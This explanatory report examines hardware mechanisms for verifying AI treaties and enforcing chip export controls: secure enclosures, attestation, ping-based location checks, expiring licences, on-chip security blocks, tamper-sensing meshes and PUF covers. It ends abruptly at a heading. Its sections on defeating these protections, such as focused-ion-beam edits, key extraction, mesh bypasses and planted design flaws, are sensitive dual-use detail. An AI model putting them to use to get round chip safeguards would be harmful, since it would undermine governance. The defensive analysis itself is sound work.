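# Secure enclosures around AI servers and racks, compared with tamper resistance in each chip

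## Why would a treaty need stronger protection for AI chips than an export control does?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for AI calculations, together with its memory. Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of accelerators at once, in large data centres, and governments now use control over the chips as a way to control AI. The United States, for example, restricts their export. Some researchers would go further and use hardware to police an international agreement on AI. Devices inside each data centre would record what the accelerators compute, or block computations that the agreement forbids. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues for starting with hardware because compute is a physical asset, and other parties can place checkable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms, the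 other main inputs to AI.

Under a treaty, the hardware that checks a state's compliance would sit in a building that the same state owns and guards, and some states have laboratories that can open a chip and alter it. One proposed remedy is a secure enclosure, a physical boundary around the equipment that is hard to open, or that cannot be opened without leaving a trace or triggering an automatic response. The boundary could surround a single chip or something much larger.

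### Chips, servers, racks and pods

Nvidia's NVL72, an example used in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), shows how accelerators are grouped into servers, racks and pods. One rack, a tall cabinet, holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in 18 flat trays, four to a tray. Each tray slides into the rack and is in effect a server. It has two circuit boards, each with two accelerators, a general-purpose processor and two network cards. Nine switches connect all 72 accelerators at high speed, and pipes bring cooling liquid directly to the chips, which each give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Some installations spread the 72 accelerators over two racks. A pod is a group of accelerators, in one or more racks, that work on a single job. An NVL72 can be a pod by itself or part of a larger one when optical cables link it to others.

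The largest training runs need many racks. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 related chips with slower connections. Anyone breaking a limit on training at that scale would need thousands of accelerators free of supervision.

### Proof at a distance and the hardware behind it

Harack and colleagues call the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state assessing the evidence the Verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each state may have to be both at once.

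A Prover relies on attestation for much of what it can show from a distance. An accelerator with this feature holds a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign a statement about what it is and what software it runs. The Verifier can check the signature without visiting the machine or knowing where it is. The key and the small circuit around it form the root of trust. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements on any computer. Someone who tampers with the circuitry, for instance by resetting a counter that tallies computations, can make the accelerator sign false figures with its genuine key. The reliability of attestation therefore depends on how well this hardware is physically protected.

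Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open or alter, so an attack takes more skill, money and time. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace of an intrusion for an inspector to find; the simplest example is a seal. Tamper-responding hardware detects an intrusion and acts at once. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from erasing the secrets on a chip to permanently destroying the chip. One proposed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines a secure enclosure with a small auditable processor that monitors the accelerator. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it would respond to tampering by wiping the signing key, and could also blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator to disable it permanently.

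A single device can combine tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response. Resistance lasts only until an attacker has a large enough budget. Evidence is useful only if an inspector returns to check for it, and a response requires sensors that still have power when the attack comes. Harack and colleagues warn that resistance and evidence are simple in theory but very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily on breaking them. They use the word "tamper-proof" only for hardware that exists in theory.

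### What a smuggler wants

Export enforcement faces a different opponent, smugglers who make a business of evading the US rules that have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

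Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest account of how to estimate such a number. Its median is 466,000 chips diverted by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. The median equals about 660,000 H100s in computing power, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The research group added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market and how much each one sells. The two methods agreed fairly well, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is so wide because no one can observe what share of the diversion investigators have detected, which may be as little as 10 percent or as much as 80.

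Customs records also show a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The number of diverted chips was still in dispute on 3 December 2026, when senators pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang about it. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses the questions that the hearing left unanswered.

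Smugglers mostly use the methods of ordinary trade fraud. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In the largest case that Epoch AI lists, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of steering $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through company. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

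None of this requires opening a chip, and smugglers have a financial reason not to. Chips sell only if they work, and a risky operation on each one would ruin some of them. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices may be one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. If removing a protection cost more than that margin, smuggling would lose much of its profit, even if a good laboratory could remove the protection.

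The latest American measure regulates buyers and sellers. In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the export limits by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil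 now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company, because the Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there.

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had loosened controls by moving Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. But the remote access that the November rule addresses is a large source of compute for China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

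The rule places duties on companies that make, sell, move or operate chips, and doesn't require the chips themselves to resist tampering. Export controls can also be useful even if some chips are smuggled. Feldgoise told Tavenner that complete prevention is impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Proposals to check where chips are would help by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs.

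### What a state can do

The Prover can violate a treaty without moving any chips. The accelerators can stay where the Prover declared them, with the correct serial numbers, while running computations the treaty prohibits. The Prover also has the chips for years, controls who enters the building, and can practise on spare chips of the same model until an attack works.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a state could assign more people to cheating than a company could. A company that deceives its own regulator risks whistleblowers, so it would probably tell only a few trusted people; the Volkswagen emissions fraud, one of the larger known examples, involved dozens of employees. A state that cheats in secret could assign hundreds of specialists, because this is close to the ordinary work of its security services. These specialists might image a chip and edit its circuits, add hidden links between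 clusters that the treaty keeps apart, or steal the keys that authorise the devices.

A state may also have helped make the hardware. Rivals are unlikely to trust a device that only one of them designed, so each will naturally want a share in the design, which gives each a chance to plant a weakness. Petrie and Aarne describe a state that steers the design of an enclosure so that it doesn't stop a particular kind of laser attack. They think such flaws may be very hard to guard against with confidence.

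Inspecting a finished chip is not enough to establish that it can be trusted. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no technique that can image them without destroying the chip. Destroying a sample is of limited help, because there is no known way to prove that it is identical to the chips in use. The Prover also worries that hardware from a rival's factory might contain a back door for spying on its owner.

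### Three tiers of attacker

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers by what they can do to a device they possess.

Commercial actors make up the lowest tier. They want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and they mostly attack logic, by exploiting weak firmware checks or rearranging a workload to look like something else. Signed firmware and secure start-up, which exist in some form on chips such as the H100, can in principle counter these attacks. The middle tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. With commercially available equipment, they can infer a secret from fluctuations in a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. A smuggling network would belong in one of these two tiers, although its customer might belong in the top one. The top tier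 consists of states with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, whose staff can remove a chip's packaging, place fine probes on its internal wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam.

Ansari then claims that these laboratory attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable state. On this view, the greater danger from a state is in the supply chain, where a single back door inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage spreads through an entire production run. Physical protection can then be useful without being perfect. It has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. When the attacker is a state, it has to leave traces that inspectors can find, an approach modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material.

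The claim is plausible for frontier training, which takes thousands of accelerators. But Ansari gives no cost per chip to support it, and it holds only if breaking one chip doesn't make the next easier to break. A firmware flaw or a secret shared by many chips would violate that condition. Petrie and Aarne describe one such case, a protection that makes a chip's firmware unreadable after tampering. A state that obtained one working copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single rogue employee of the manufacturer, could unlock all its devices. Some attacks also need very few chips, so the difficulty of compromising thousands would not prevent them. Harack and colleagues point out that one doctored device inside a trusted group of machines could expose large amounts of sensitive data. Public sources do not firmly establish how much physical attacks cost at scale.

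### Covert and overt adversaries

Whether a state minds being caught matters as much as its technical capability. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only where they expect to escape notice, from overt adversaries, who no longer mind if others see the breach. The same government can change from a covert adversary to an overt one within a year.

Protection against a covert adversary has to produce evidence that lasts until someone inspects it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because a state could not then tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Suppose that a tenth of the enclosures in a data centre bear traces of an intrusion, and that an inspector always recognises the traces on an enclosure they examine. If the inspector examines 50 enclosures chosen at random, the chance of finding no traces is 0.9 to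 the power of 50, or about one in 200. If only one enclosure in a thousand bears traces, the same inspection misses them about 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to detect the mass conversion of chips but not tampering with a handful, and it fails in both cases if the attacker can repair a seal well enough to fool the inspector.

Inspections and seals don't help once a state decides to break the treaty openly. It can send the inspectors home, and the other parties will already know about the violation without checking the seals. Erasing the signing key also achieves little, because the state wants computing power and no longer needs attestations. So the protection has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can cut out the part that enforces the rules. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary for any credible promise about future use, since a state could otherwise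 make the promise, keep the chips and remove the safeguard later. A state that no longer needs secrecy could also have thousands of experts search for flaws, and a flaw in the enforcement logic might give them a method that works on every chip the state owns.

Ansari's standard of tamper evidence therefore addresses a state that cheats secretly but does little to stop one that breaks the treaty openly. Whether that gap is serious depends on what the treaty uses the hardware for. If the chips only report, the other parties stop receiving reports on the day of the breach and must respond politically. If the parties rely on the chips to keep enforcing the rules after a government abandons the treaty, they need a tamper response that a state cannot defeat in time.

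### Where the boundary could run

Seals and sensors both need a surface to protect, so somebody has to decide what goes behind it. Petrie and Aarne list a single chip, a single accelerator board, several accelerators in a tray, many in a rack, and larger arrangements up to an entire data centre. Harack and colleagues also don't assume that enclosures belong only around the AI chips. If the boundary is on the chip, an attacker has to work at microscopic scale and may have to start again with every unit, but no inspector can fully examine the chip. A boundary around a rack can be made of parts that people can see and measure, though one successful breach exposes every accelerator behind it.

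## What can protections built into each chip do, and where do they stop?

Recent Nvidia accelerators already run only firmware signed by Nvidia, and they can identify themselves to a remote server. Researchers have proposed adding features such as location checks, licences that expire, and built-in switches that stop a chip when its permission isn't renewed. The existing features came from commercial computer security, while the proposed ones are mostly meant to counter theft and smuggling. How well each would withstand an attack by a state depends a good deal on what it was designed to stop.

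### From secure boot to confidential computing

An accelerator depends on firmware, low-level software that controls how the hardware behaves. Anyone able to replace the firmware could, for example, switch off a counter that tallies computations. Secure boot is the standard defence. When the chip powers up, it first runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. That program uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature on the next piece of firmware, and it halts if the signature is wrong. Each piece then checks the one after it. The owner can still install updates, but only those that the manufacturer signed. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the code, but the code may still contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit without forging a signature.

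Nvidia describes how attestation works in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring data-centre accelerators. A small program on the server requests measurements of the accelerator's firmware and configuration. The accelerator signs them with credentials that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. The program sends the signed measurements to another Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily, or whenever the owner requests one.

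A company can reasonably rely on Nvidia to check whether its machines are running as they should. Two rival states would find this harder to accept, because Nvidia, an American company, issues the credentials, writes the firmware and supplies the values that its own service uses for the comparison. A treaty could assign the comparison to a joint body, but the root of trust would still come from the manufacturer.

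Confidential computing builds on attestation. It runs a job in an isolated part of the machine that the operating system can't read, and encrypts the data that passes between the accelerator and the rest of the server. A cloud customer can request an attestation and release the key to its data only if the result is satisfactory. Its commercial purpose is to let a company rent a machine without trusting the people who run it.

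A treaty could use the same property. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It suggests that chips could report how much computation a training run used, or let outside auditors evaluate a model, without giving anyone direct access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. It also proposes encrypting the connections between accelerators, which would help show which chips are working together and could limit the size of a group.

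Some of the raw data for such reports is already available. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips, according to Ansari. But Nvidia made these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, and recommends them only for near-term domestic regulation, where the operator cooperates.

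### Finding a chip by the delay of its signals

Location checks can use the same kind of key. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the number was sent must have come from within 300 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light moves more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the reply arrive early, so the method is better at showing that a chip is near a server than that it is far away.

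Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared this technique, which they call ping-based location verification, with its alternatives. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they considered physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from a chip's network connections, and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions, and pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one. They still consider inspections useful for following up a suspicious result.

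An older estimate in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is that a scheme based on ping delays would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The chips would need only new software.

The location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough for an export investigator to determine whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. But the check can't distinguish between two data centres in the same city or show who is using the chip. A customer in China who rents an accelerator in Malaysia would therefore pass, as would a state that breaks a treaty using chips that never leave their declared building.

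A location check also has to establish that the right chip is answering. The key that signs the reply is stored on the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract it. Another computer at the declared address could then use the key to answer promptly for a chip that is somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose recognising each accelerator by small physical differences in its hardware, without using a key. Their first version re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

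### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates which country an accelerator is in from attestation data and the delay of its signals to Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States, so that these companies can verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

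Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, far fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number diverted to China. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and, as Voltgrid News points out, didn't explain which chip generations the requirement covers or what happens to an operator that declines. The service can monitor Hopper (the generation that includes the H100) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the newer two.

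The data-collection program is open source, and the customer installs it on its own servers. It can read information from the machine but can't change anything on it. An operator with something to hide could leave it off some machines, and an auditor would have to notice that those machines had sent no reports. This design is sensible for companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a government that already has its chips has less to lose by leaving the program off.

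Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

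The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account, which Nvidia has neither put in writing nor confirmed.

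In the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, a security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site count as one. If the Commerce Department chose audits, an exporter might comply without any change to the chip. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes these passages and objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move things before the auditors come. Rehman has no legal training, but the problem is familiar from nuclear inspections.

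The bill also does not require enforcement inside the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If that clause survives, the law will help to find diverted chips but won't require anyone to build in a way to disable them.

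Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders of both chambers had already agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, and Scott's approval was the last they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The defence bill was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

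### Licences that expire

Authorities can learn from a location check that a chip is missing, but they still have to find and recover it. An expiring licence would disable the chip wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues describe such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing. After using that amount, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new licence. Their example is an export to a country where thieves or resellers might divert the chip.

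*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how existing security features could support this. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence that it hasn't used before. The licence is a short message, signed with the regulator's private key, that states an allowance. The chip checks the signature, checks that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for instance, would fail) and adds the amount to a meter. The meter then counts down with each tick of the chip's clock. Clock ticks are a poor measure of how much useful work the chip has done, but they closely track time in use, which a regulator can easily write a rule about.

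The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. The operator can store several licences in advance so that work isn't interrupted. The regulator can enforce an inspection or a location check by refusing to renew a licence until the operator passes it.

Firmware is the quickest way to introduce such licences, but the whole defence then depends on a few places in the chip. An attacker who defeats the signature check or freezes the meter can run the chip indefinitely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks could exploit such single points of failure, and proposes spreading the licence check across the entire chip.

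### Thousands of switches on one die

In Petrie's design, a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) contains thousands of small security blocks. Each block independently enables or disables a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data left or right.

A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory built into its wiring, then adds to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and each operation reduces it by one. When it reaches zero again, the block stops its part of the logic, and the calculations that depend on it fail. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a shielded chip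 in an unknown place.

Each licence is tied to a new 128-bit number, so an old licence can't be reused. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about one in 10^25.

The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, adding about half a percent to the 80 billion in an H100.

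Petrie tries to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once but defenders must succeed every time. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the neighbouring circuits. The main tool for this is a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild tiny connections, but the common type, which uses gallium, has a coarser resolution than the features on chips of the 7-nanometre generation or later. Petrie would also put the transistors of the security check right beside those of the operation it controls, so that an edit to one risks ruining the other.

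If each block needed its own edit, freeing 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks apiece would take more than 50 million successful edits. The design would therefore bring the claim that laboratory attacks don't scale much closer to true. It would also make reading out stored data, a common kind of attack, less useful, because the main version of the block stores only a public key. An attacker who read the whole block still couldn't sign a licence.

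Some failures would affect all the blocks at once. Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key or broke the signature scheme, perhaps with a quantum computer, could license every chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to sign together, and mixing several kinds of block on the same die.

One alternative block uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into it and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 random positions, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would disclose at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. That would take about 33 million (2^25) attempts, or roughly a year with a one-second wait at each attempt. Unlike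 the main design, this one stores a secret on the chip that a laboratory might extract.

Petrie mainly considers attacks by a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips on a large scale. The "ambitious" case is a state that openly attacks chips in its possession. Such a state may have helped design or make the chip, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. To detect planted flaws, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. But as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that the destroyed sample matches the chips in use.

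Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexHEG approach puts the rules in a single guarantee processor behind such a boundary. This is easier to harden physically, but a breach there defeats all the protections. Nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its traffic through that processor. Petrie also lists secure enclosures among the defences that could supplement the blocks.

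### Why put protection in the chip at all?

A protection built into a chip at the factory stays with the chip when it is resold or exported, and doesn't depend on a locked room at its destination. Petrie grants that physical control of data centres is the most straightforward form of governance. But commercial pressure and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where the chip itself may be the only thing the authorities were ever able to influence.

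Few companies would have to take part. O'Gara and colleagues note that a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for those chips would hardly affect the rest of the industry. Manufacturers might also benefit, because regulators might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries if they could see where chips were. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments would probably need extremely high confidence before withdrawing existing controls.

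They also see these mechanisms as a way to keep options open, because policymakers don't yet know which rules they will want and can't add a missing circuit in an emergency. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to create biological weapons. If the chips already had an off-switch, governments could act on such a discovery within days.

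Under a treaty, the same feature would give whoever issues the licences great power. An issuer that refused to renew them, or lost its keys, could stop a country's AI industry. Shared signing reduces the risk that one rival will abuse this power, and distributed backups protect against the loss of keys. A government would still have to accept that it can't run its own chips without the consent of others, and for some governments that may be a larger obstacle than any engineering problem.

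### The laboratory problem

Nvidia did not design confidential computing on Hopper to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. That was reasonable for a product whose customers mainly worry about malicious software and curious cloud staff. Those customers can expect a large cloud company to guard its own building, but in a treaty, the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion.

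Physical attacks published in 2025 broke some attestation systems, so a Verifier can't take a valid signature as proof that the hardware behind it is sound.

Nvidia claims more protection for its newer chips. It advertises confidential computing across a whole Vera Rubin rack, including the links between chips, which should make it harder to read data by tapping a connection. Nvidia also presents attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin as confirmation that a chip's configuration is current and free of tampering. But attestation compares measurements of firmware and settings with expected values, and those measurements could stay the same after somebody alters the chip's circuits. Neither claim is evidence that the chip would withstand months of attack in a state's laboratory.

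O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against physical attack, potentially including attacks by states, among the open problems for every mechanism they discuss. Most of the measures above can serve their original purposes without it. A location check that adds to a smuggler's costs is worth having even if a state could defeat it, and signed firmware stops a company from quietly deleting a meter. The lack of protection becomes a serious problem when a treaty depends on the same features to restrain a government.

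### How long new chip features take

Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and reports that no functional prototypes exist. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it fully, and that it would take about four more years to become widespread enough. On that estimate, if work began in December 2026, on-chip metering would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

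Measures that need only new software or firmware could arrive much sooner than redesigned chips. Nvidia, for example, already offers Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on servers they own. But such measures are also easier to attack. Faster engineering would shorten the redesign, but the new chips would still spread only as quickly as owners replaced the accelerators they already have, and a state planning to cheat would have good reason to keep its old ones.

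Ansari also argues that governments can impose such features now because so few companies make advanced chips, but the industry may not stay that concentrated for much longer than it would take to develop and roll out the features. A state with its own factories could build accelerators without the protections, and a treaty would then have to cover those factories or provide another way to secure their chips.

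## How does an enclosure detect an intrusion and respond to it?

Chips with new features would take years to replace the accelerators already in use, but an enclosure could be fitted around existing hardware. Enclosures also have a long commercial history. Banks and governments keep cryptographic keys in small computers called hardware security modules (HSMs), which constantly check for physical attacks and erase their secrets when they detect one. Much of the design of AI enclosures comes from HSMs.

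An attacker who wants to tap the wires between an accelerator and the processor that supervises it might drill through the enclosure's wall and push a needle through the hole until it touches the circuit board. Sensors may detect the drill in the wall or the needle in the space behind the wall. The alarm then has to erase the keys or disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the alarm.

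### A mesh in the wall

In most HSMs, a foil covered with thin conductive tracks surrounds the electronics. The tracks run back and forth so close together that a drill will almost certainly cut one. A circuit inside continuously measures their resistance and raises an alarm when it changes. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of such active sensing at around a millisecond.

The width of the tracks and the gaps between them determine the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues calculate in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) that if the tracks lie in overlapping layers with no visible gaps, any drill at least twice as wide as a track will sever one. If the gaps are as wide as the tracks, the drill has to be three times as wide as a track. The researchers knew of no commercial mesh fine enough to guarantee detection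 of holes smaller than about 0.3 mm.

IBM's 4765, a cryptographic card for servers, has a mesh of this kind on four layers. The layout varies from card to card, so an attacker who maps the tracks on one can't simply reuse the map on another. IBM embeds the mesh in an opaque resin that is hard to remove with tools or solvents. HP's Atalla module is much simpler. Its tracks are 1 mm wide, and its two covers press against the circuit board so that prying them apart breaks several electrical connections.

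A patient attacker can try to avoid cutting a live track by exposing part of the mesh, wiring across it and then removing the bypassed section. In *Can't Touch This* (2022), Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a 5 mm square in a mesh 10 cm square would change the resistance by only 0.25 percent. A good circuit can measure that change, as long as temperature doesn't change the resistance by a similar amount.

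A bypass is harder to measure in a larger mesh. A single mesh around a server 45 cm wide, 76 cm deep and 9 cm high would have about 90 times the area, so the same bypass would change its resistance by less than 0.003 percent. Designers could divide the wall into many small meshes, but each would need its own connections and measuring circuit.

Joints are another weak point, because a fine needle may fit between a lid and the board beneath it. Wrapping the mesh foil around the whole device closes most joints but leaves openings where power and data cables enter. Meshes are a mature technology for cards, but a rack would need a much larger area of mesh and protection for far more cable openings.

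### A wall that contains the key

A mesh that only raises an alarm doesn't work when its monitoring circuit has no power. Enclosures can avoid this problem with a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from the random physical features of an object. Damage to the object changes those features and so destroys the key.

Immler and colleagues' PUF is a flexible circuit board, 14 cm square and a quarter of a millimetre thick, that covers the protected electronics. Sixteen electrodes in one layer cross 16 in another, forming a grid of 256 capacitors of roughly 50 picofarads each. Small manufacturing irregularities make neighbouring capacitors differ by up to about 0.13 picofarads, in a pattern that nobody can predict.

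At the factory, the device measures 128 of these differences and calculates a key from them. It encrypts its sensitive data with the key, then deletes the key and stores only the information it needs to correct for measurement noise later. Each time it powers on, the device checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, measures the cover again, rebuilds the key and decrypts the data. While the device is off, its memory holds no key to steal, so the enclosure doesn't need a battery.

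The team measured 115 covers and drilled holes in several. They estimate that a single 0.3 mm hole spoils at least 23 of the 128 measurements. An attacker who didn't repair the damage would have to guess about 80 bits of missing information, or about 10^24 possible values. The check for broken electrodes would also have detected the hole, so the team had to turn it off to study the hole's effect on the key. A 0.2 mm hole is still certain to break an electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole may not be. Very thin drills are also short. A 0.3 mm bit can drill about 4.5 mm deep, but the circuit board lay 7.4 mm below the cover's surface.

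One measurement of the whole cover takes 38 milliseconds. At start-up, the circuit averages ten measurements to reduce noise, which takes 384 milliseconds. Once the device is running, the same electrodes act as an alarm, and the device erases its decrypted secrets if a capacitance moves too far from its starting value or changes too quickly. This alarm is essential because an enclosure that relied on the PUF key alone could respond too late. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds.

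The key is also vulnerable while the device uses it, because it passes through wires and registers that an attacker could read with a fine probe or a laser. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those parts without first destroying the PUF.

A PUF must be sensitive to damage but stable in normal use. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this as a dilemma, because the design must tolerate some environmental change without also tolerating an attack. The heat of an accelerator would make this harder.

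*B-TREPID* (2018) presented an earlier battery-free PUF, an envelope around the entire device. The envelope needed a custom manufacturing process, whereas the later cover uses ordinary circuit-board technology available from many suppliers. Even so, surrounding the server in the example above would take about 46 covers of the tested size. Manufacturing defects also become a problem when such fine tracks span a large area. Immler and colleagues studied only attempts to penetrate the cover and left the design of the seam that attaches it to the board for other work.

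### Radio waves in the space behind the wall

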